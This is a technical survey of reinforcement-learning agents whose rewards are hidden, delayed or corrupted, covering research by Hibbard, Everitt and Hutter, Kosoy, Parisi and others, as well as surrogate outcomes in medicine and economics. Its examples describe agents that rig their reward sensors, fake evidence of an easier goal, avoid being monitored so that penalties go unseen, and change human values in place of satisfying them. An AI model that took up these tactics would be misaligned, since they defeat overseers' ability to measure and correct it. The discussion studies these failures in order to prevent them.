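Part of the answer is that a history contains actions as well as observations. Suppose the agent makes the same observations in two histories but turns on the delusion box in only one. A utility function that takes only observations must give both histories the same value. Hibbard's agent uses its model to infer what was probably happening in each. It does not treat a display it chose itself as evidence about the world, just as the health worker would learn nothing from a temperature tag she had forged.

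The agent also compares plans before it acts, using its present beliefs about what each would bring about, not how satisfied it will later believe itself to be. If the agent will update correctly, these two standards agree, because the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief. They differ when a plan would corrupt the updating. Someone deciding whether to enter Nozick's machine, for example, can foresee that she will later be mistaken about her achievements, and she need not count that mistake as a success. Hibbard gives a similar reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. The drug would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his relationships, but he judges the choice by what he cares about now.

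Everitt and Hutter show what can go wrong when an agent judges by its later beliefs. Their chess-playing agent does not know its true utility function and has to learn it from rewards. It considers two possibilities:

| Possible utility function | Present probability | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. If it then treats this reward as genuine, it will become certain that losing is good, since the utility function that makes losing bad would have given −1. An agent that judges plans by these later beliefs values the rigged loss at 1 and a neutral position at 0, so it chooses to lose. Losing is worth only 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 by its present beliefs, so it should prefer the neutral position.

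Under both possibilities, this agent's utility function is defined over the world, yet the agent behaves just like a reward maximiser. It fakes evidence that it has an easier goal, rather than faking success at the goal it has.

An agent could avoid this by always using its present probabilities for the two functions, but then it would never learn which is true. If it instead updated its probabilities after each reward, and chose its actions by whatever they were at the time, it would have a motive to avoid learning, so that its future self would not pursue a different mixture of goals. Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent's actions instead. It may take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe have the same probabilities as the rewards it would expect from its uncertainty about the utility function alone. The rigged loss fails this test, because the agent is certain of observing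 1 but thinks there is only a one in three chance that a loss truly deserves it. For the actions that pass, Everitt and Hutter prove that expected utility reduces to

V(a) = Σ_s Σ_u P(s | a) · P(u) · u(s)

where P(u) is the present probability of each utility function. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it cannot expect to push its beliefs in a convenient direction.

In a small simulation with 20 states, a reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor was rigged to show the highest reward. The restricted agent took only permitted actions, and under most settings these led only to states where the sensor was not rigged. The theory covers only one action followed by one reward, and it requires the agent's two sets of probabilities to agree whenever its sensor is not rigged. Everitt and Hutter suggest ways for a designer to achieve this agreement but leave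 the general problem open.

### When the reward signal is corrupt

An agent need not tamper with its reward signal for the signal to be wrong. In a boat-racing game, Amodei and Clark (2016) trained an agent that found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It collected high rewards and lost every race. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat such cases together with sensor faults and wireheading. In their model, each state s has a true reward R(s), and a corruption function C turns this into the reward the agent observes:

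observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

If C leaves the reward unchanged in a state, the signal there is accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then always shows 1. Ordinary noise would average out over many visits, but the robot would see 1 every time it stood in the shower.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can do much better than the worst one. They measure performance by regret, here the shortfall in true reward. For every policy,

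worst-case regret ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes a cake. These may be the true rewards. In the mirror world, the shower is worth 0 and the cake 1, but the corruption function swaps the two values. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. At every step, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. The better it does in one world, the worse it does in the other, so its regret must be large in at least one of them.

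An engineer would normally know something about where corruption can occur, so a second theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* assumes that some states are known to be uncorrupted and that only a few of the others are corrupt. It also assumes an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state, stay wherever it likes, and find many states with high true rewards. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can have nearly the highest possible regret. More surprisingly, so can an agent that maximises expected *true* reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence.

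The second agent has the kind of goal that Hibbard recommends and would leave a state it recognised as corrupt. But after visiting every state, it will usually settle in whichever one it expects to give the most true reward. The proof constructs another world with identical observations, in which that state is corrupt and nearly worthless. The agent has no evidence to distinguish the two worlds, so it settles in the same state in both, even though it cares about the true reward. It may still do well on average under its own prior, because the theorem concerns worst-case regret.

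The difficulty arises because the agent learns about the reward of a state only by being in that state. If the robot gets a false reward reading in the shower, nothing it sees elsewhere can reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. The robot might read stories in which people value clean houses and baked cakes, or a person might occasionally assess a situation carefully. Everitt and colleagues consider these two sources the safest of those they compare, and conclude that richer data can sometimes completely overcome corruption caused by systematic sensor errors.

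They also suggest making the agent optimise less hard. Suppose 100 states appear to have high rewards and 2 of them are corrupt. An agent that seeks the highest reward reading may choose a corrupt state, but an agent that picks one of the 100 at random has only a 2 per cent chance of doing so. The method works best when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and the agent gives up some reward.

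If the reward comes from a person's judgment, an agent could also corrupt the person. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) calls this corrupting the reward generator. An agent that learned to satisfy human values might find it easier to change those values than to satisfy them. Hibbard proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If outcomes are judged by the values people held before the agent acted, the agent gains nothing by changing those values.

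### AIXI with other goals, and histories that end

The original AIXI maximises a sum of rewards, so it is an observation-based agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to utility functions that assign a value to a whole history of actions and observations, which may be infinite. These functions take only the history as input, but they can account for hidden states indirectly. For example, Hibbard's u(h) is the expected value of a hidden outcome given the history, and a discounted sum of these values would fit the paper's definition. A utility function over histories can also give a low value to any history in which the agent turned on a delusion box.

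Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous so that an optimal policy exists. Roughly, this means that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. In their example of what can happen without continuity, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Pressing one step later always earns more (0.9 at step 10, 0.99 at step 100), but an agent that never presses earns nothing, so no policy is optimal.

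The extension also has to handle histories that stop. Some environments AIXI considers are programs that at some point produce no further output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. As a result, the probabilities AIXI assigns to possible next observations may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the extension must specify how to treat the missing 0.1.

The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. The designer must then assign a value to histories that end. The original AIXI counts the rewards received up to that point, which amounts to assuming a reward of zero at every later step. This makes death attractive to an agent whose rewards are all negative. A general utility function could instead give a high value to a history that ends with Kosoy's bodyguard robot stepping in front of the bullets, if that makes it likely that the person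 escaped.

Wyeth and Hutter offer another interpretation, in which the history may well continue but the agent's hypothesis doesn't predict how. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, each of which supplies the missing predictions differently. Wyeth and Hutter study a rule called the Choquet integral, which here values a plan at the lowest expected utility it has under any distribution in the set.

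They describe a "perilous" environment in which the interpretation makes a difference. At each step the agent can choose action 1, for a reward of 1, or action 2, for a reward of 2. But each time it chooses action 2, there is a one in two chance that the history ends before it receives the reward. Rewards at step t count for 2⁻ᵗ. If the agent always chooses action 1, the total is

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... = 1

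If it always chooses action 2, it has a probability of 2⁻ᵗ of still receiving rewards at step t, so on the death interpretation the total is

2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3

An agent that regards the ending as death should therefore choose action 1. On the other interpretation, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the agent expects at least 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 whenever its hypothesis still holds, for a total of 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. Under this pessimistic rule, the agent should choose the riskier action. If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations give the same values.

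Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability represents a real chance of death, but they also say that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. The choice between the death interpretation and the pessimistic rule could determine how an agent acts when its goal extends beyond its own existence. Under the death interpretation, the robot bodyguard's designer can directly specify the value of its sacrifice. Under the pessimistic rule, the robot would value the sacrifice as if the worst possible history followed, including one in which it later saw that the person had been killed, so it might not step forward.

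## Learning when the reward is hidden

The health worker in the vaccine example had a correct model of how spoilage, tag readings and values are related, so she only had to plan. An agent without such a model may not know what its actions do or what they are worth, so it also has to learn while it acts.

A reinforcement learning agent usually tries an action, sees the reward and adjusts. If the reward is hidden, it can try an action many times and still not know what the action is worth. A planner that can't test its goal can still choose the action that is best under its prior, but researchers usually expect more of a learner. Given enough time, it should do almost as well as an agent that knew the truth from the start.

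### A problem that no agent can learn

Kosoy's two-hypothesis example in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that learning can be impossible when the reward is hidden. The agent starts in a state worth 0.5. After that, one of its two actions always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The agent knows what each state is worth, and it can recover from a wrong choice by switching actions at the next step. But it can't learn which action is better, because every observation is identical.

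Bayesian regret measures what this ignorance costs. For each environment e that the agent considers possible, V*(e) is the best score available to an agent that knows the environment from the start, and V_π(e) is the score of a learner following policy π. The regret is the average difference, weighted by the prior:

Bayesian regret = Σ_e P(e) · [V*(e) − V_π(e)]

Suppose the learner considers the two hypotheses equally likely, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. An informed agent always picks the right action and scores

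0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9.5

Whatever policy the learner follows, it has an even chance of being right at each step, so its expected score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 and its regret is 4.5. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 does not help, since the informed agent then scores 99.5 and the learner 50. A learner that could see its rewards would know the better action after one try, and its regret with a discount factor of 0.9 would be only 0.45.

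If the learner replaces the hidden reward with effective reward, this loss is no longer visible. The learner's expected score stays the same, by the law of total expectation, but the informed agent's score changes.

| Reward used for scoring | Informed agent | Learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Effective reward | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Effective reward is an average over the learner's uncertainty, so here it is 0.5 for both actions at every step. In Kosoy's explanation, the informed agent now knows how its observations will behave but must compute its reward as if it did not know the environment. Its extra knowledge therefore does not increase its effective reward, and the learner seems to have nothing left to learn. This also holds for unequal priors. A learner that gives one hypothesis a probability of 0.6 scores 5.9, so its true regret is 3.6, but its regret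 in effective reward is still 0.

### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

In this example, the good state and the bad state differ in value, but the agent could never observe any difference between them. Kosoy avoids this problem by attaching rewards only to what she calls instrumental states. Two situations are the same instrumental state if they would give the agent the same probabilities of observations whatever it did from then on. Every situation in the example produces only blanks, so there is only one instrumental state, which can have only one reward. This approach excludes the unlearnable problem but does not solve it.

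The reward for a mixture of states must also be the average of the rewards for those states. Suppose an agent can press one of two switches, once, and see whether a lamp lights. Its instrumental state consists of x, the probability that the left switch lights the lamp, and y, the probability that the right one does. A reward of (x + y)/2 is acceptable. To estimate it, the agent can toss a coin to choose a switch, then record 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of this record is (x + y)/2.

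A reward of 1 when two switches have the same effect, and 0 otherwise, is not acceptable. If a coin toss decides whether both switches work or neither does, the lamp lights half the time whichever switch the agent presses. The same is true if the coin decides which one of the switches works. The reward would average 1 in the first arrangement and 0 in the second, although no single press could distinguish them.

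Kosoy adds a requirement of continuity, which roughly means that consequences in the far future can make only a small difference to the present reward. She then proves that every reward function meeting these conditions has a matching experiment, which consists of a policy that is certain to stop eventually and a rule that turns the resulting history into a number. The average of that number equals the reward of the starting state, so the estimate is unbiased. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to stop, with any bounded scoring rule, defines a reward function of this kind. A single estimate can still be far off, because Kosoy's proof allows results anywhere from −2 to 2 for rewards between 0 and 1, so the agent may need to repeat the experiment many times.

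The estimate concerns the starting state because the experiment may change it. For example, when Clippy opens the shutter of its box, it ruins the paperclips inside. The closed box still has a definite reward, determined by what Clippy would see if it opened the shutter.

Suppose Clippy has scrap for 1,000 batches and two lever sequences to choose from. One makes a good paperclip 70 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but Clippy does not know which is which. If it never opens the shutter, it can expect 600 paperclips. If it tests each sequence 20 times and uses the apparent winner for the rest, it loses the 40 tested batches but can expect about 654 paperclips. If it tests each sequence 50 times, it is surer which one is better but can expect only about 627. If it checks every batch, it learns the most but ends up with no paperclips. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning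 With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) concerns a related case in which the harm from measuring comes later.

### How fast the agent can learn

Kosoy's regret bound covers agents that see the whole state but do not know what it is worth, like the robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. Her learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighting each by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. It then runs its reward experiment, updates its beliefs and picks again.

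As this agent becomes more patient, its average regret per step falls towards zero. If γ is the factor that discounts rewards at each step, the bound on this regret shrinks roughly as the cube root of 1 − γ. An agent that looks a thousand times further ahead has a bound about ten times smaller, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The bound is larger if the reward experiment takes longer, if the agent loses more reward while recovering from a bad position, or if it must distinguish between a richer class of possible reward functions. As γ approaches 1, the complexity of the environment's dynamics stops affecting the bound, though Kosoy warns that it could still matter a good deal in practice.

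The theorem requires the reward experiment to have a bounded expected length and the environment to have no traps, meaning mistakes the agent cannot recover from. Kosoy did not cover the case where the agent cannot see the whole state, leaving it for later work.

Death is usually a trap, and it also complicates the definition of reward. If a dead agent receives a special blank observation forever, every world in which it is dead produces the same observations, so all those worlds are one instrumental state with one fixed reward. The bodyguard robot therefore cannot prefer a death that lets the person escape to one that does not.

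Kosoy considers treating the dead agent as a ghost that still receives observations but can't act. A robot with a camera, for example, might model the video as continuing after its shutdown. Worlds with different aftermaths would then be different instrumental states, but she thinks this construction is too fragile to guarantee reasonable behaviour. The agent could also follow its prior with no guarantee of learning, but that would bring back the original problem.

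Kosoy is more hopeful about an agent that consults an outside advisor before taking irreversible steps. Rewards for states after the agent's death could then be arbitrary, though the agent would still need a safe experiment to learn the rewards during its life. She expects that a regret bound can be proved for such an agent but has not proved one. The agent would never test what its death was worth and would have to trust the advisor about it. She speculates that people who die for others are in a similar position, with society as the advisor. On that model, self-sacrifice makes sense for one person but not for humanity as a whole.

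### Paying to see a reward

Kosoy's experiments can be long and disruptive. In the simplest kind, the agent pays a fixed fee to see the reward it has earned. Krueger, Evans and colleagues study this arrangement in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020). One of their motives is clinical trials, where the rewards are patients' outcomes and doctors need expensive tests to measure them. At each step the agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay to see the reward, which it earns either way.

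They begin with a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs. If μ* is the best arm's average payoff, R_t is the payoff in round t, c is the fee and Q_t is 1 when the agent pays and 0 when it doesn't, then

regret = E[ Σ_t (μ* − R_t + c·Q_t) ]

The best strategy is to accept a penalty to observe the reward for some number of rounds, then stop observing for good. A round without observing leaves the agent with the same information and less time to use it, so if observing was not worthwhile before that round, it is not worthwhile afterward.

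Deciding when to stop is hard. Many learning algorithms rely on optimism, treating each uncertain action as if it were as good as it plausibly could be. Others use Thompson sampling, acting on a hypothesis picked at random according to its probability, as Kosoy's learner does between experiments. Neither method can determine when an agent should pay. Paying makes pulling any arm worse by c under every hypothesis, so an agent that only does what is best under some hypothesis will never pay. Kosoy's learner avoids this problem by scheduling its experiments separately.

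Estimating the value of one observation at a time also fails, because a single extra payoff seldom changes which arm seems best. The agent therefore stops exploring too early, as the health worker would have if she had ignored what a second tag made possible. When each payoff is 0 or 1, an exact calculation has to consider on the order of n²ᴷ states of belief for K arms and n rounds. For six arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10⁴⁸ states.

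Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb in which the agent estimates how many looks it would take to change its mind about the best arm, then multiplies that number by the fee. It pays only if the total is less than the regret it expects from committing now (scaled by an adjustable constant). If ten looks at a fee of 2 might change its mind, for a total of 20, and committing now has an expected regret of 50, it should keep looking. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and fees of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the best alternative at either fee, but it coped better with the change of fee. Two of the alternatives ignored the fee and sometimes did badly as a result.

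In problems with many states, the agent can also choose which states' rewards to query. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so there is no point in querying that position's value. The agent can learn how its actions change its state without making queries, then query rewards only where the answer might change its route. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates this problem to Bayes-adaptive decision processes, in which the agent plans over its own changing beliefs as well as the state of the world.

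### Partial monitoring

The bandit with a fee belongs to a broader class of problems called partial monitoring. In each round, a learner makes a choice, earns a payoff and receives feedback that may not reveal the payoff. For problems with two possible outcomes, Krueger and colleagues cite a classification with four categories, based on how fast the worst-case regret must grow with the number of rounds n.

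| Category | Growth of regret | Over a million rounds, if the constant is 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One action is best whatever happens |
| Easy | n^(1/2) | 1,000 | Ordinary bandit |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | 10,000 | Bandit with a fee for seeing payoffs |
| Hopeless | n | 1,000,000 | No useful feedback from any action |

The category depends on which actions the learner can compare. A problem is globally observable if the learner can estimate the difference in average payoff between any two actions that could be best, using combined feedback from all its actions, including those it would never take for their payoff alone. It is locally observable if, roughly, the learner can compare two closely competing actions using only the feedback from those two. A problem is hopeless if it is not globally observable, and hard if it is globally but not locally observable.

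In the bandit with a fee, the best action is always to pull some arm without paying, but doing so reveals nothing about the reward. The agent can compare the arms only by paying the fee. The problem is therefore globally but not locally observable.

A rough calculation shows how a fee for seeing rewards makes regret grow faster. If two arms differ by Δ in average reward, the agent needs about 1/Δ² looks to tell them apart. In an ordinary bandit, each look at the worse arm loses Δ, so learning which arm is better adds about 1/Δ to the regret, while never learning adds about nΔ over n rounds. These are equal when Δ is n^(−1/2), and the regret is then n^(1/2). With a fee of 1, each look adds 1 to the regret however close the arms are, so learning adds about 1/Δ². This equals nΔ when Δ is n^(−1/3), and the regret is then n^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the gap that causes the most regret is 0.01,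 and the agent needs about 10,000 looks to detect it.

Dividing n^(2/3) by n gives an average regret of n^(−1/3) per round. Kosoy's bound has the same rate, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of n. Her agent also has to interrupt rewarding actions to learn how much reward they give.

### Monitored decision processes

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) allows the state to change, unlike a bandit problem, and does not assume that the agent can always see the reward by paying a fee. Its example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the house. The owner may be out, and a sensor may be broken or in another room. The robot may therefore have to plan ahead to get feedback, for instance by trying a new way of washing dishes when the owner is at home.

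The monitor determines whether the agent sees its reward. Like the environment, it has its own states and responds to the agent's actions. When it hides the reward, the agent receives the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable reward", instead of a number. The agent aims to maximise the sum of the environment's rewards, seen or unseen, and any rewards or penalties from the monitor itself.

Replacing ⊥ with zero gives the agent a reason to avoid observing negative rewards. Suppose moving between places A and B gives a reward of −10 in one direction and 2 in the other, while moving between B and C gives −1 in one direction and 1 in the other. The agent can turn the monitor on or off at each move. If it counts unseen rewards as zero, it will go back and forth between A and B, turning the monitor on only for the move that earns 2. It will estimate a gain of 2 per round trip when it actually loses 8.

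Parisi and colleagues compared several treatments of ⊥ on a grid of nine cells, with a goal worth 1 and penalty cells worth −10. Monitoring cost 0.2 per step. They ran each algorithm 100 times and got the same kind of policy every time:

- An agent that counted ⊥ as zero walked over the penalty cells unmonitored and asked for monitoring only as it reached the goal.
- An agent that skipped its update whenever it saw ⊥ learned to pay for monitoring at every step. In a version where it had to press a button to start monitoring, it moved at random while the monitor was off.
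- An agent that recorded the average reward it had seen for each action in each cell, and used that average in place of ⊥, learned the best policy in every version.

The last method works because the reward depends on the environment and not on the monitor, so what the agent learns when it can see the reward still applies when it can't. Parisi and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can keep reaching every state, every reward is sometimes visible, and the monitor never shows a false reward. An agent that always saw the rewards learned faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

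### Why optimism fails

The proof assumes that the agent keeps exploring, and optimism does not guarantee this. An optimistic agent tries whatever it rates most highly, and normally, if the reward is lower than expected, it lowers its estimate and tries something else. In the corridor with two coins, an agent that collects a coin without pushing the button sees ⊥ instead of the reward, so it does not lower its high estimate and keeps going back to the nearer coin. Using a table of average rewards does not prevent this, because the agent has to see rewards before it can fill in the table.

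In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from the agent's estimates of reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and targets the least-tried pair. It heads for that target whenever (log t)/N is above a set threshold, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the target's count. Otherwise, it takes the action it estimates is best. To reach a target, it uses separate estimates of how quickly it can get there. It can always update these, since it can see whether it has arrived even when it can't see the reward. Parisi and colleagues prove that such an agent tries every action in every state infinitely often but spends a vanishing share of its time exploring.

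The experiments tested the method in small environments with a large coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1. Some also contained hazards or a current that pushed the agent back. The experiments paired each environment with monitors of increasing difficulty. One randomly hid non-zero rewards half the time, others imposed a penalty of 0.2 for observing the reward, and the hardest required a correct sequence of penalized actions before it showed any rewards. The baselines were optimism, random exploration and three methods that give bonuses for trying unfamiliar actions.

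Optimism did best when the agent could see every reward and its actions had predictable results. Hiding rewards at random was enough to make an optimistic agent settle on poor policies. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs for every combination of environment and monitor.

### When some rewards can never be seen

These guarantees require every reward to be visible under some circumstances. Kazemipour and colleagues consider this too strict for real tasks, where a supervisor may never be available in the evening or sensors may not cover every room. They therefore define good behaviour for problems in which some rewards stay hidden for ever, following a proposal in an appendix to *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. The definition has three steps:

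1. Take all the problems that no experience could distinguish from the actual one. They have the same states, actions, movements and monitor, and differ only in the rewards that the monitor never shows.
2. Pick the worst of them, in which every such reward has the lowest possible value.
3. Call a policy minimax-optimal if it is the best policy for that worst case.

If the agent can see each reward at least some of the time, there is only one problem in the set, and the minimax-optimal policy is the optimal one. In the example of the snake, the gold and the path whose end the agent can never see, the minimax-optimal choice is the gold.

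Minimax differs from maximising expected utility because it ignores the agent's probabilities for the hidden reward. Suppose the treasure chest is worth 1, the gold 0.1 and the snake −10, and the agent has good reason to be 99 per cent sure that the unseen path leads to the treasure. The expected utility of that path is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, but a minimax-optimal agent still takes the gold. The agent avoids relying on a prior it cannot test, but it also ignores a prior that may be good. Minimax also gives no guidance in cases like Kosoy's two-action example, where both rewards are always hidden and the agent has to assume the worst of each.

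A pessimistic agent could mistake a reward that is hard to see for one it can never see. To address this, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent alternate between two kinds of episode. In one, it pursues reward, assuming the worst about any reward it has never seen. In the other, it looks for unseen rewards, guided by an upper estimate of the chance that another try will reveal one. This estimate falls with each failure, so the agent gives up gradually. After n failed tries, the estimate is 1 − e^(−β/n), where β is an adjustable constant. If β is 3, it is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred.

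They prove that, with high probability, the agent falls noticeably short of the minimax-optimal policy on only a limited number of steps. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. An agent that sees a reward on one try in twenty may need about twenty times as long to learn as one that sees it every time. They also show that, in a simpler bandit setting, no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence on ρ.

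The main test was a grid called Bottleneck, with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and some cells whose reward of −10 the monitor never showed. The agent had to press a button to see any other reward. The new algorithm learned to avoid the hidden cells and reach the treasure, even when the monitor worked only 5 per cent of the time. Telling the agent in advance how that unreliable monitor worked cut the steps it needed by about 30 per cent. The method from *Beyond Optimism* kept visiting the hidden cells because its initial estimates of their rewards were random and no observation ever corrected them. On 48 benchmarks taken from that earlier work, the new algorithm did better than the earlier method on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

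The Bottleneck comparison is less decisive than it looks. The earlier method also eventually learns to avoid the hidden cells if its initial guesses are pessimistic, although it was still slower with the more complicated monitors. The hidden cells were also as bad as possible, so pessimism did the agent no harm. If some had contained high rewards, the new algorithm would still have avoided them.

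Both algorithms also treat each cell separately, so the agent cannot use what it sees in one place to infer a hidden reward in another. Parisi and colleagues imagine a robot that nobody ever monitors while it waters the plants. It has learned from its owner's reaction that spilling water while washing dishes is bad. A person would infer that spilling water near the plants is bad too. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* takes a step towards this kind of inference by replacing the table of average rewards with a model that can generalise from one situation to others like it. With such a model, the robot would have evidence about a reward it never sees, provided spilled water matters to the owner for the same reasons in both places.

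## Distant outcomes and the proxies that stand in for them

An agent with a goal in the distant future has to infer late results from early ones. A school authority that cuts class sizes for five-year-olds may want those children to earn more as adults. This goal is testable, because evidence about their earnings will eventually exist. But if that evidence takes thirty years to arrive, it will come too late to inform the decision to cut class sizes, and thirty more year groups will have started school in the meantime.

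The authority therefore relies on a proxy, an observable quantity that it uses in place of an outcome it cannot observe in time. Test scores are the obvious candidate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and several others. Cancer researchers measure tumours because deaths may take years to occur, and technology companies that care about long-term effects run most of their experiments for two weeks or less.

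### What makes a proxy valid

A proxy can be closely correlated with an outcome and still be a bad guide to action. The agent needs a proxy for which an action's effect on the proxy indicates its effect on the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, made this requirement part of the definition of a surrogate endpoint. An endpoint is a result used to compare treatments in a trial, and a surrogate endpoint stands in for the true one. Under the definition, a variable is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatments affect it is also a valid test of whether they affect the true endpoint.

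He gives two conditions for checking this:

1. λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)
2. λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

Here λ is the rate at which patients reach the true endpoint at time t (the death rate, for example), S is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and x is the treatment. Under the first condition, knowing the treatment adds no information about a patient's risk beyond what the surrogate history provides, so a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged must also leave the death rate unchanged. The second condition requires the surrogate to carry some information about the risk. Prentice also has to exclude treatments that change the surrogate in several ways whose effects on average risk exactly cancel.

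The first condition is hard to meet. Suppose researchers compare breast cancer screening programmes by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. Their definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but strict enough that women with the diagnosis have the same risk whether or not they attended screening. As Prentice notes, these requirements conflict. A broad definition includes milder cancers, and screening may change the proportion that are mild.

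A proxy is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might serve as a proxy for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories could help compare educational programmes meant to prevent lung cancer, but they would be useless for comparing drugs meant to prevent the disease regardless of whether people smoke.

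### The surrogate index

Prentice's criterion concerns whether a treatment has an effect, not how large the effect is. Athey and colleagues estimate the size by combining two sets of data. In the first, an experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and have short-term results S, but do not yet have the long-term outcome Y. The second contains older records with both S and Y, but does not show who received the treatment. The surrogate index is the expected long-term outcome, given the short-term results and background characteristics X:

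μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Researchers estimate μ from the older records and apply it to each person in the experiment. If a lottery decided who received the treatment, the estimated long-term effect is

τ = E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | untreated]

Suppose older records show that each extra point in maths goes with a chance of finishing high school that is 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one that is 0.6 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the estimated effect on finishing school is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8 percentage points. The weights come from the records, so nobody has to judge how much each subject matters.

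The estimate equals the true long-term effect if three assumptions hold:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Treated and untreated people in the experiment are alike apart from the treatment, once researchers allow for background characteristics. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** This is Prentice's first condition. The treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term results, and no hidden factor influences both those results and the outcome.
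- **Comparability.** People with the same short-term results and background have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both sets of data.

Using several short-term results makes surrogacy more plausible. An educational programme might raise wages by improving maths, language and social skills, so a maths test alone would miss part of its effect. Athey and colleagues also describe an online shop that uses clicks on advertisements to predict sales. The prediction works for informative advertisements, but clickbait attracts clicks from people uninterested in the product. If the shop also measures how long visitors stay, it is less likely to mistake clickbait for good advertising.

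### A test over nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. To see whether they could have predicted this increase, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and estimated the index from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in the programme.

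| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Effect predicted by the index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was within half a point of the nine-year result. The average effect over those quarters was nearly twice the nine-year result, because the programme's early advantage later faded. Companies often use the short-run effect on a metric to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric, sometimes after multiplying it by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls a short-run effect used this way an "autosurrogate". The right factor for Riverside after six quarters would have been about 0.55, but an evaluator could have learned that only from the long-run results of similar programmes.

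After one quarter, the index predicted only about a sixth of the true effect, and nothing in the two data sets indicated the error. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions have no testable implications when the experiment lacks long-term outcomes and the older records do not show who received the treatment. Although the evaluator's goal is testable, the proxy's validity cannot be tested before the outcome arrives.

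Athey and colleagues had the long-term outcomes, so they could check both assumptions. Surrogacy clearly failed with data from three or fewer quarters, but with six they found no sign of a violation. Comparability failed even with six. Riverside's residents had an average employment rate about 1.1 points lower than that of people elsewhere with the same early results and background, a gap chance would not easily explain. The prediction was still good, but the evaluators could not have counted on that. Most of the precision in the figure of 6.1 came from the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without the comparability assumption, the range was −7.6 to +19.4.

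Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier studies. An evaluator of a new job-training programme could then use the six-quarter index because it had worked before. This is reasonable if the new programme works in much the same way as the old ones, which is again an assumption about comparability.

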